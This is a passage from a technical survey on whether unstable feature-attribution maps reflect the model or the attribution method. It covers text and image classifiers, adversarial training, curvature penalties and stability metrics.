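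The assumption fails even for simple models. The function that returns the larger of two inputs uses a different input on each side of a tie. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first compares the second feature with 3. If such a tree then used income for values below 3 and age for values above it, it could approve two applicants with values of 2.99 and 3.01, one because of income and the other because of age. A map that stayed the same would be wrong for one of them. *ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. That is too strong, since a linear model creates no such conflict, but it is right about models that switch between features.

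Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the method, writing that the gradient map "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs". They therefore propose defences that leave the attribution method unchanged, such as converting the inputs to discrete values and training the network to be less nonlinear.

### What an unchanged label rules out

When a model gives the same label after a small input change, that is weak evidence that its reasoning stayed the same. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a two-class model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time. They call it a logic trap to blame the attribution method for a changed map when the model's reasoning may have changed.

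To show that this happens in trained networks, they needed to observe the computation without using an attribution method, because the reliability of those methods was in dispute. They therefore built a two-stage text classifier, in which an extractor selects some of the words and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The extractor passes on only the words, because its internal activations could carry information about the rest of the text. It selected 20% of the words in SST-2 film reviews and 40% in MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 85.6% on SST-2 and about 66% on MNLI.

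Ju and colleagues then attacked this model with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms to change a model's label. They kept its settings for preserving meaning but changed its goal, which was now to change which words were selected as much as possible while keeping the label the same. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original. The table shows the similarity between the selections before and after the attack as an F1 score, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no words in common.

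| Dataset | Up to 10% of words replaced | Up to 20% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 0.52 | 0.43 |

On SST-2, the original and attacked selections had no word in common for 31.8% of the sentences at the lower limit and 50.5% at the higher one. SST-2 sentences average about 19 words, so the extractor selects about four. Two random sets of four words out of 19 have no word in common 35% of the time, and their average F1 score is 0.21. So after an attack on 10% of the words, the classifier received a selection only slightly more like the original than a random one would be, and it still gave the same label.

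This is good evidence against the hidden premise, at least for this network. A faithful map of the words that the classifier used would have to change completely for about a third of the sentences. But the extractor makes an all-or-nothing choice, so a tiny change can replace one word with another that was almost tied with it. An ordinary BERT classifier has no such step and may be steadier. The extractor also reads the whole sentence, and its computation may have changed less than its selections. The experiment doesn't establish that the reasoning of DistilBERT or RoBERTa changed when Sinha and colleagues attacked their maps, but it does mean that nobody can assume it stayed the same.

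Asking which of the two maps looks more sensible doesn't help much. In another experiment, Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. A faithful map would presumably give the question little weight in many of these cases, but most readers would think the map was wrong.

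### Adding noise to the output

Tang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by bypassing the model. They left the text alone and added noise to the probabilities that the attribution method receives from the model. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise, the new probability is

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k+\varepsilon_k}{1+\sum_i\varepsilon_i}.$$

For comparison, they added noise to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They chose the noise levels so that both kinds of noise left the model with similar accuracy. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on three networks and four datasets. Rank correlations between the original and new maps fell clearly as the embedding noise increased, but stayed the same at every level of output noise. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model is probably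 the main source of unstable explanations. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) cites their work and that of Ju and colleagues as a reason to work on the model's robustness.

The result may have a simpler explanation. The formula has one noise value per class. If the same values apply to every altered copy of the text that the method submits to the model, the noise only adds a constant to each probability and divides the sum by another constant. A Shapley score is a weighted sum of differences between outputs, so the added constant cancels and every score is divided by the other constant. If that constant is positive, the ranking cannot change. The same is true of LIME if its linear model has an intercept and no penalty on the coefficients.

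Tang and colleagues could have avoided this by drawing new noise for every copy. But their strongest noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for probabilities between 0 and 1, so the rankings would probably not have survived it. The stable rankings are therefore weak evidence about the attribution methods. The conclusion may still be right, but the decline under embedding noise does not establish it, because that noise passes through both the model and the method.

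### When an unstable map must be wrong

Whether the model is responsible also depends on what the map is supposed to measure. For the function that returns the larger of two inputs, the gradient map and the Shapley map are both exact, yet when the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the gradient map flips and the Shapley map barely changes. Any correct measure of how the output responds to a tiny change must flip here, but a correct measure of what each feature adds to a baseline of zero need not. The model is therefore responsible only for changes that every faithful method of measuring the same quantity would have to show. Using the gradient to find out what the features add is a wrong choice of method, even though the gradient is accurate.

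In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that testing a model with a single attribution method cannot show that its explanations are stable in general. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared attribution maps from before and after fine-tuning. To rule out changes caused by corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position in the image separately.

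| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Elangovan and Ting found that LayerCAM maps were most stable on InceptionV3 and Grad-CAM++ maps on DenseNet201. They call this a complete reversal, but only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times. They also changed the model rather than the input. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which used input noise, the more stable network also depended on the attribution method. Gradient maps were far less stable on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, while RISE maps were more stable on ViT-B/16.

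In some cases, an unstable map does prove that the method is wrong. Suppose a map is meant to predict how much the output falls when a particular large change $I$ is taken away from the input, as in the infidelity measure. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, the true fall, $f(x)-f(x-I)$, can differ between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$. If the map's two predictions differ by more than that, they cannot both be right. Writing $e(x)$ for the size of the prediction error at $x$,

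$$e(x)+e(x')\;\ge\;\big|I^\top\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big)\big|-2L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, by Yeh and colleagues, shows in an appendix that when a map is much more sensitive than the model, the gap between the two sensitivities sets a lower bound on the worst infidelity in the neighbourhood.

The function that returns the larger of two inputs is an example. The perturbation $I=(0.5,\,0)$ lowers the first feature by 0.5. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient map is exact for tiny changes, but for this larger one it predicts that the output will fall by 0.5. The output falls by only 0.01, because the second feature is then the larger one, so the map is wrong by 0.49. At (0.99, 1.00), the map correctly predicts no change.

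This version of the argument replaces the hidden premise with a requirement that the model's output be smooth, including at the altered inputs $x-I$. Researchers can at least try to bound that smoothness. The argument cannot be used against a gradient map that is meant to describe only tiny changes, because the correct attribution can then change abruptly even when the output is smooth.

Even a proven error at one input is weak evidence about how useful a method is. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep finding counterexamples, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves out information and so will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input space. An attack that finds the worst perturbation for each image does not measure this.

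### Different standards for debugging and understanding

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the main objection to their own tests at the end of their 2018 paper, where they ask whether a map should be stable when the model is not. Their example is an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise. The object matters in every image, but the noisy pixels that matter vary from one image to the next, which raises the question of whether the map should include those pixels.

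They answer that it depends on the purpose. A developer debugging the classifier wants to trace the output back to everything that influenced it, so the map should include the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it represents needs to know which aspects of the input the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood. For that purpose, they think the map may need to be even more stable than the model.

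This is a sensible answer, but the two purposes require describing different things. A map without the noisy pixels summarizes the model's behaviour over a neighbourhood of inputs and no longer fully explains one prediction. A developer who mistook it for a full explanation would miss the fault in the classifier. A stable map also does not guarantee insight into the phenomenon. If a hospital prints a marker on every scan of a cancer patient, a model can rely on the marker consistently, and a very stable map will highlight it.

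Subhash and colleagues describe the danger of applying an explanation to similar inputs where it is wrong. This danger exists whether the method or the model is responsible for the instability. Suppose a lender's score is the larger of an income rating and a savings rating. An applicant at (1.00, 0.99) learns from her gradient map that only income matters, raises her income rating by 0.01 and gets a score of 1.01. A similar applicant at (0.99, 1.00) relies on her map and also raises his income rating by 0.01, but his score stays at 1.00. Her map misled him, although it was correct for her and his own would have been correct for him. A Shapley map would have shown both applicants that savings matter about as much as income, but it would not have shown her which rating to raise.

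After its decision-tree example, *ExSum* similarly concedes that erratic behaviour makes a model harder to understand, because people can't find patterns that carry over from one input to the next. On this view, explanations must be stable to be understandable, but stability doesn't show that they are correct. If a faithful map is too unstable for its users, they need either an attribution method that answers a different question or a change to the model.

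### Robust predictions without stable maps, and the reverse

Prediction robustness and map stability can come apart, and the gap can be large. Take a linear classifier with 10,000 features and weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the logit by

$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1.$$

In a two-class model where this logit decides the class, moving it from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability of the original class from 62% to 38% and changes the prediction, but the gradient map does not change. Random input changes of the same size would typically move the logit by only 0.01.

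Other methods would not reveal the problem either. The Shapley score of a feature in this model is its weight times its distance from the baseline value, so the attack changes each score by 0.0001. The Shapley map moves a Euclidean distance of 0.01, while the input moves a distance of 1. A tester who looked only at the maps would rate this classifier excellent and would not learn that its predictions are easy to overturn.

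The function that returns the larger of two inputs has a stable output but an unstable gradient map. Changing both inputs by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01, but it can shift all of the attribution from one input to the other.

"Robust" therefore needs a precise meaning before anyone can use it to predict a stability score. Lin and colleagues point out that a bound on how fast the logit changes limits the change in Shapley and occlusion maps with fixed replacement values, and that a bound on how fast the gradient changes does the same for gradient maps. A proof that the predicted class stays the same for every perturbation within some radius does not limit the change in any of these maps, because the logits can still vary as long as the same one stays highest.

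Subhash and colleagues report that Tan and Tian proved in 2023 that robust models give more robust explanations than non-robust ones. The two examples above show that this cannot be true of gradient maps if "robust" refers only to the output. The theorem must therefore use a narrower definition of robustness or apply only to certain methods.

For methods that remove features, Lin and colleagues partly separate the model's responsibility from the method's. They bound the change in the map by the product of a factor for the model and a factor for the method. Shrinking all of a method's scores towards zero would make its factor arbitrarily small, but the scores would then mean nothing. They therefore require each score to lie between the smallest and the largest difference that adding the feature ever makes to the output. Every method that meets this condition and combines the outputs linearly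 has the same factor, $2\sqrt d$. They conclude that the robustness of these maps in some sense reduces to the robustness of the model.

That conclusion concerns guarantees for exact scores, and methods with the same guarantee can still differ in practice. Lin and colleagues also derive a bound that depends on the method, based on the Euclidean distance between the full lists of $2^d$ outputs. With ten features, the bound multiplies this distance by 3.3 for occlusion, 0.45 for Shapley values and 0.06 for Banzhaf values, which give every subset of the other features equal weight. Methods that average over many subsets cancel out more of the errors that affect each output separately.

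### Two tests that isolate the method

One way to isolate the method is to apply it to a model whose correct map is constant. The gradient of a linear logit is the same everywhere, so any change in the map from a method meant to estimate the gradient must come from the method. The tester has to explain the logit rather than the probability, because the softmax is nonlinear and would make the size of the gradient vary. Shapley values vary even for a linear model, but by a known amount that the tester can subtract.

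Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in effect ran this test on their two-feature data. LIME and SHAP gave stable maps for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. However, they illustrated the result with only a few points.

Testing on a linear model can reveal faults such as the jumps that LIME's bins cause, but not sampling noise in Shapley values. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount in every order, so a single random order gives the exact score. In a neural network, that amount depends on the order, so the estimate varies with the orders the method samples. A sampling method that gives exact scores on the linear model can therefore still be noisy on the network being explained.

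Running a method repeatedly on one input keeps the model and the input fixed, so all the variation comes from the method. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which looks for altered inputs with a different prediction) and a baseline that assigned random scores. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 records from four tabular datasets.

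This gives 50 scores for every feature of a record, from which they estimate a probability distribution. They measure the separation between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features as

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A map is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a separation of at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a separation of 0.9 means that the average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The two features would then swap places in about 3% of runs, if their scores vary independently.

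With a random forest as the model, SHAP had a higher $k$ than LIME for every record in the customer-churn and diabetes datasets. On the heart-disease data, SHAP matched or beat LIME for 74% of the records, and LIME matched or beat SHAP for 36%. Random scores matched or beat DiCE for 96% of the churn records.

SHAP's perfect results on two datasets are partly due to the number of samples, which Conti and colleagues note was large enough to make the scores practically identical from run to run. This kind of instability comes from the method and can be reduced with more computation, without changing the model.

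The value of $k$ still depends partly on the model. It falls if the method produces scores that vary more between runs, but also if two features really are almost equally important. In tests on synthetic data, Conti and colleagues drew the true importances from progressively narrower ranges, and $k$ fell although LIME had not changed. To isolate the method's effect, a tester should report the spread of the scores as well as $k$. Conti and colleagues also acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect result. For example, a method that returned the same map every time would do so if no two features shared a score.

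Repeated runs also make it possible to subtract sampling noise from an ordinary stability test. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average map over many runs at $x$, and $\sigma^2(x)$ the sum of the variances of its scores. For independent runs at $x$ and $x'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2=\|\mu(x)-\mu(x')\|^2+\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(x').$$

Two runs on the same input differ only because of noise. Suppose the average squared distance between maps is 0.09 for two runs on the same input, whether original or perturbed, and 0.25 for one run on each. Noise then accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25, and the remaining 0.16 is the squared distance between the average maps, so they are 0.4 apart.

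*The Attribution Impossibility* uses a similar control for retrained models. Across 20 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 87% of feature pairs had an unstable order. When the network stayed fixed and only the reference data for SHAP changed, 11% did, falling to 4% with four times as much reference data. Sampling noise was therefore a small part of the instability, although the comparison involved retraining rather than changes to the input.

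Some of the distance between the average maps comes from the method rather than the model. LIME's bins and Grad-CAM++'s division by near-zero values are faults that repeat identically in every run, so averaging does not remove them. A plain gradient map has no sampling noise, so if it changes under a small perturbation, repeating the run does not help explain the change.

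## What happens to map stability when the model is made more robust

A tester can measure the model's part in an unstable map by keeping the attribution method fixed and changing the model. The 2018 figure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola shows this kind of comparison. LIME and SHAP gave stable maps for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network, where the two methods also often disagreed with each other.

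A linear classifier is too simple for most tasks that need a network, so later researchers kept the architecture and changed the training. Khan and colleagues limited each layer's Lipschitz constant, and Lin and colleagues used stronger weight decay. Both groups found more stable maps. Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, is a harder test because it is designed to make the predictions robust, not the maps.

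### Why adversarial training flattens a model

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could make within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the correct class. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. It repeats small steps of the fast gradient sign method and brings any pixel value that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

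If $\epsilon$ is small, the attacker can move the logit by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Training can reduce this effect by making the gradient small around the training data. Yeh and colleagues add the effect of curvature. For a two-class model with logistic loss, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big]+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|H(x+\delta)\|\Big].$$

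The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of absolute values when the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately, and $H$ is the Hessian. Yeh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training in effect penalizes steepness and curvature, which should make gradient maps more stable.

The inequality supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because it is an upper bound on the adversarial loss. A low adversarial loss does not force the terms on the right to be small. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to the logit raises the adversarial loss by at most 0.01, because the logistic loss never changes by more than the logit does. But the second derivative of the added term reaches 10,000.

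More recent theory describes the effect on the gradient's size more precisely. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks of rectified linear units. They start from a known result that, for an absolute-error loss, adversarial training equals ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can change within the attacker's limit. They then let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates. In the limit, training picks a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among those, the smallest value of

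$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f].$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the data, $[f]$ measures the complexity of the function, and $\alpha$ is the ratio of the weight decay to $\epsilon$. Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to push many of those values to zero, which explains why the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks often concentrate on a few pixels.

However, a small gradient can still be unstable. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has the gradient $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has the gradient $(½,½)$ everywhere. The absolute values of each gradient add up to 1. An attacker who may change each feature by $\epsilon$ can raise or lower either function by exactly $\epsilon$, so the two have the same adversarial loss wherever their outputs are equal. Yet the maximum's gradient map switches from one feature to the other where $x_1=x_2$. The complexity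 term, weight decay, favours the average because a kink requires larger weights, so any gain in stability in this example would come from weight decay and not from the attacks.

### Yeh and colleagues' test on digits

Yeh and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST by comparing a regular network with an adversarially trained one from earlier work. They measured max-sensitivity and their faithfulness score, infidelity. The table shows four of their eight methods, and lower values are better in every column. They built the "Square removal" map to minimize infidelity when square patches are removed from the image, and they used the same kind of removal to measure infidelity here.

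| Attribution method | Max-sensitivity, regular | Max-sensitivity, robust | Infidelity, regular | Infidelity, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Square removal | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Both measures fell for every method. The elevenfold drop in the first row is probably too large, because its starting value of 2.32 conflicts with the 0.56 in the paper's other table. Starting from 0.56, the drop is less than threefold. The SHAP and square-removal figures for the regular network match across the two tables, so their smaller drops are more reliable.

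Infidelity can fall when a network is made more robust even if the maps describe it no better, because infidelity is in squared units of the output and falls automatically if the output responds less to the removal of pixels. Infidelity fell by a factor of between 6.7 and 8.6 for all four methods, including square removal, which was already close to the best possible map. An output that varied 2.8 times less would produce about the same improvement. The error of gradient times input rose slightly relative to that of square removal, from 5.3 times as large to 6 times.

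### Clearer maps

People noticed that robust networks had clearer gradient maps before anyone had a good explanation. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure how closely the map resembles the image. They call this the alignment:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x^\top\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

For a linear two-class model $w^\top x$, the alignment is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$, which is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary and so the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In this case, a more robust prediction always comes with a map that looks more like the image.

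Etmann and colleagues tested the link in deep networks by training 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with penalties of different strengths on the squared gradient of the loss. The penalty makes networks more robust without adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single network, alignment and robustness were strongly correlated across individual images on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet, so a clear map of a photograph doesn't indicate that the prediction for that photograph is robust.

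Alignment is also a poor substitute for faithfulness or stability. A method that returned the image itself would have the highest possible alignment, and its maps would change only as much as the image did, whatever the model computed. Evidence that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear is more relevant to stability. In Etmann and colleagues' upper bound on robustness, the share due to the linear part of the network rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust. On MNIST the share fell, so this effect depends on the task.

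The benefit also depends on the attribution method. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues applied nine methods to 12 ImageNet networks, including standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. They measured how well the maps located the main object, not how stable the maps were. Adversarial training significantly improved localization for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. It made no significant difference for Grad-CAM, or for methods that alter the image, such as LIME and RISE.

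The two faithfulness tests in the same study gave opposite results. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first and tracks how fast the class probability falls, the robust networks did better with every group of methods. In the insertion test, which adds the same pixels to a blank image, the standard networks always did better. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute both results to the networks' confidence, which averaged 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. Lower confidence lowers the probability curve, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Faithfulness scores from two different networks are therefore hard to compare, even when the attribution method is the same.

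Training a network to have clear gradients can also make its predictions more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to have small gradients that point in the same direction as maps from an adversarially trained network. These networks were more robust to attack than ones trained only to have small gradients. Noack and colleagues argue that the networks were not simply copying the robust one, because using SmoothGrad versions of the target maps improved robustness further. They do not offer the procedure as a practical defence because it requires a network that is already robust.

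### Standard and robust versions of the same network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports the most direct recent test. On each of three image datasets, it compares three versions of a network: one trained normally, one trained adversarially, and one trained adversarially with an added block that blurs the activations in an early layer. The other training settings were the same. The researchers computed gradient and Integrated Gradients maps for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly, then added Gaussian noise to the images that left the predictions unchanged.

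On every dataset, the structural similarity between maps before and after the noise was lowest for the normally trained networks. Adversarial training raised the similarity, and blurring raised it further. For these methods and datasets, training for robust predictions also made the maps more stable, without any change to the attribution methods.

Another score in the same study, relative output stability, got worse. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so lower is better. Adversarial training raised it in all six combinations of dataset and method, with one of the largest increases from 11.03 to 13.12 and the smallest from 5.56 to 5.60. The researchers conclude that maps of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. But adversarial training is meant to make the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator. If it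 halved the change in the map and cut the change in the logits to a quarter, the ratio would double even though the maps had become more stable. The higher ratio therefore does not contradict the improvement in structural similarity.

Blurring lowered the ratio again in all six cases, though never to the level of normal training. Other filters gave mixed results. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a mean or median filter brought the ratio below that of normal training. On Fashion-MNIST, the median filter raised the ratio for Integrated Gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

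In the same study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps from the three versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the classification was 2.02 with normal training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. Some described the maps from adversarial training as sharper but incomplete. The students could judge only how convincing a map looked, so these ratings do not show which maps were more accurate.

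The gains in robustness and stability come with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. The table combines results from this study and from Nourelahi and colleagues. The two studies used different attacks, so the last two columns are comparable only within a row.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack, normal training | Under attack, adversarial training |
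|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 9.5% | 67.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| ResNet, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2% | 56.3% | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 77.1% | 66.1% | 0.5% | 41.8% |

Training also takes a lot of computation. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack ran for 40 steps before every weight update, and each step required a forward and backward pass.

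Mehrpanah and colleagues propose reducing curvature by training with a larger learning rate, which takes much less computation. Large steps overshoot in narrow valleys of the loss, so training tends to settle where the loss changes slowly with the weights. Such networks also tend to respond smoothly to the input, because the first layer multiplies the input by the weights, so a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the weights. They prove that a larger learning rate lowers the expected curvature, but only for a network close to the end of training and under a further assumption about its layers.

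Researchers compared training at a larger learning rate with adversarial training, direct curvature penalties and other methods, using ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNette. The larger learning rate gave competitive accuracy and more stable gradient maps with almost no extra computation. A direct curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long.

In transformers, a larger learning rate can make attention maps less stable. It increases the attention weights before the softmax, so the layer can concentrate on fewer parts of the image and shift its focus further. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, the larger learning rate stabilized the attention maps too. They present this as a test of their explanation, not a finished solution.

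Their results also complicate comparisons between standard and robust networks. If the learning rate alone affects map stability, a comparison is fair only when both networks use the same training settings. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that earlier work has largely failed to report this sensitivity.

### Training for stable maps

Adversarial training affects the map only indirectly. A developer can also add the change in the map to the training loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, make an adversarial copy $x'$ of each image and add the term

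$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2 .$$

Here, $f$ gives the class probabilities, KL measures how much they differ between the two images, and $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map. Training reportedly takes 16% longer. However, the attack that produces $x'$ is designed to change the prediction, so the penalty does not cover perturbations designed to change the map.

A stable map can still highlight a misleading region, so another training term pulls the map towards a reference mask of the relevant area. This may lead the network to use better features, but it makes the map less useful as a check, because a map trained to fall inside the mask is weak evidence that the prediction depends on that area.

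Penalties on the distance between maps have a different problem, which is that they don't necessarily protect the features that a user notices. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, give an example in which the perturbed map closer to the original kept only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%. They therefore train for what they call explanation thickness. For two features $i$ and $j$, with $i$ ranked higher, let $h(x,i,j)=\Phi_i(x)-\Phi_j(x)$ be the gap between their gradient scores. Thickness is the probability that the gap stays positive on the way from $x$ to a random or adversarial neighbour $x'$:

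$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\big[h\big((1-t)x+tx',\,i,\,j\big)\ge0\big]\,dt .$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because this jumps between 0 and 1, training cannot follow its gradient, so they use the average gap instead. They average it over all pairs of one top-$k$ feature and one feature outside the top $k$. For a single pair, they give the lower bound

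$$h(x,i,j)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2,$$

where $H_i$ is row $i$ of the Hessian.

The bound shows why a curvature penalty alone may not protect the ranking. Suppose the gap is 0.02, the two rows of the Hessian differ by 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The bound is then $0.02-0.05=-0.03$, which doesn't assure that the order will hold. Halving the curvature raises the bound only to −0.005, but widening the gap to 0.10 instead raises it to 0.05. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore use a training loss, called R2ET, that both rewards large gaps and penalizes the Hessian. In their experiments, R2ET protected the top features better than curvature penalties or adversarial training while keeping the model's accuracy.

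R2ET also takes less computation than adversarial training, because it doesn't search for a new attack on every input. Chen, Guo and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in a specific sense, but the attacker in their proof tries to reverse the order of the features, not to change the prediction, so the result does not imply that R2ET makes predictions robust. Stable feature rankings and robust predictions can conflict, because a wide gap between feature scores requires large gradient scores for the top features, whereas adversarial training favours small gradients.

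Training that rewards gaps between attribution scores also changes which features the model relies on. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model could reasonably give them equal weight, but this training encourages it to rely more on one. The ranking would then be stable under small input changes, though a retrained model might rely more on the other feature.

### A more stable map of a different model

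If a map becomes more stable when only the model changes, the original model must have contributed to the instability. This does not show that the method was right about the original model. Suppose a developer replaces $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with the average of the two features. At $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, the two models' outputs differ by only 0.005. The original model's gradient map flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ between these points, while the new model's map is $(½,½)$ at both. The new map would be wrong as an explanation of the original model, because raising $x_2$ by 0.001 at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ does not change that model's output.

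The example also shows why a more stable map does not prove that the gradient measures what each feature contributes. The gradient and the zero-baseline Shapley values both give the features about equal importance on the averaged function, but they differ as much as before on the original function. An attribution method can look reliable on a smooth model simply because the method's faults rarely show up there.

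Replacing a model with a more robust one changes its predictions as well as its maps. On ImageNette, the normally trained model misclassified 3.7% of images and the adversarially trained model 29.2%. The stability comparison doesn't reflect these additional errors because it used only images that every version classified correctly. Someone who must keep the original model can smooth its maps instead, but this raises separate questions about faithfulness.

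Retraining also changes maps by chance. Arends and colleagues found large differences between networks that varied only in their random seed, so a single standard network may have less stable maps than a single robust one by chance. A fair comparison needs several networks of each kind, with the same architecture and learning rate, and should report the spread within each group as well as the difference between the groups.

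## Counting only perturbations that keep the prediction

A tester who cannot retrain the model can still leave out the comparisons where the prediction itself changed. If a perturbation changes the predicted class, the two maps explain different predictions, and the attribution method is not at fault when they differ. The simplest correction is to discard every perturbed input whose predicted class changed, score the rest, and report the share kept. For a set of inputs $D$ and a perturbation $\tau$, this retention rate is

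$$\frac{\big|\{x\in D:\ \hat y(\tau(x))=\hat y(x)\}\big|}{|D|},$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) already limited its definitions of stability to perturbations that keep the prediction. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, applies this filter by default when it computes one of that paper's scores, but for max-sensitivity the filter is off unless the user turns it on. Two max-sensitivity scores from Quantus may therefore not be comparable.

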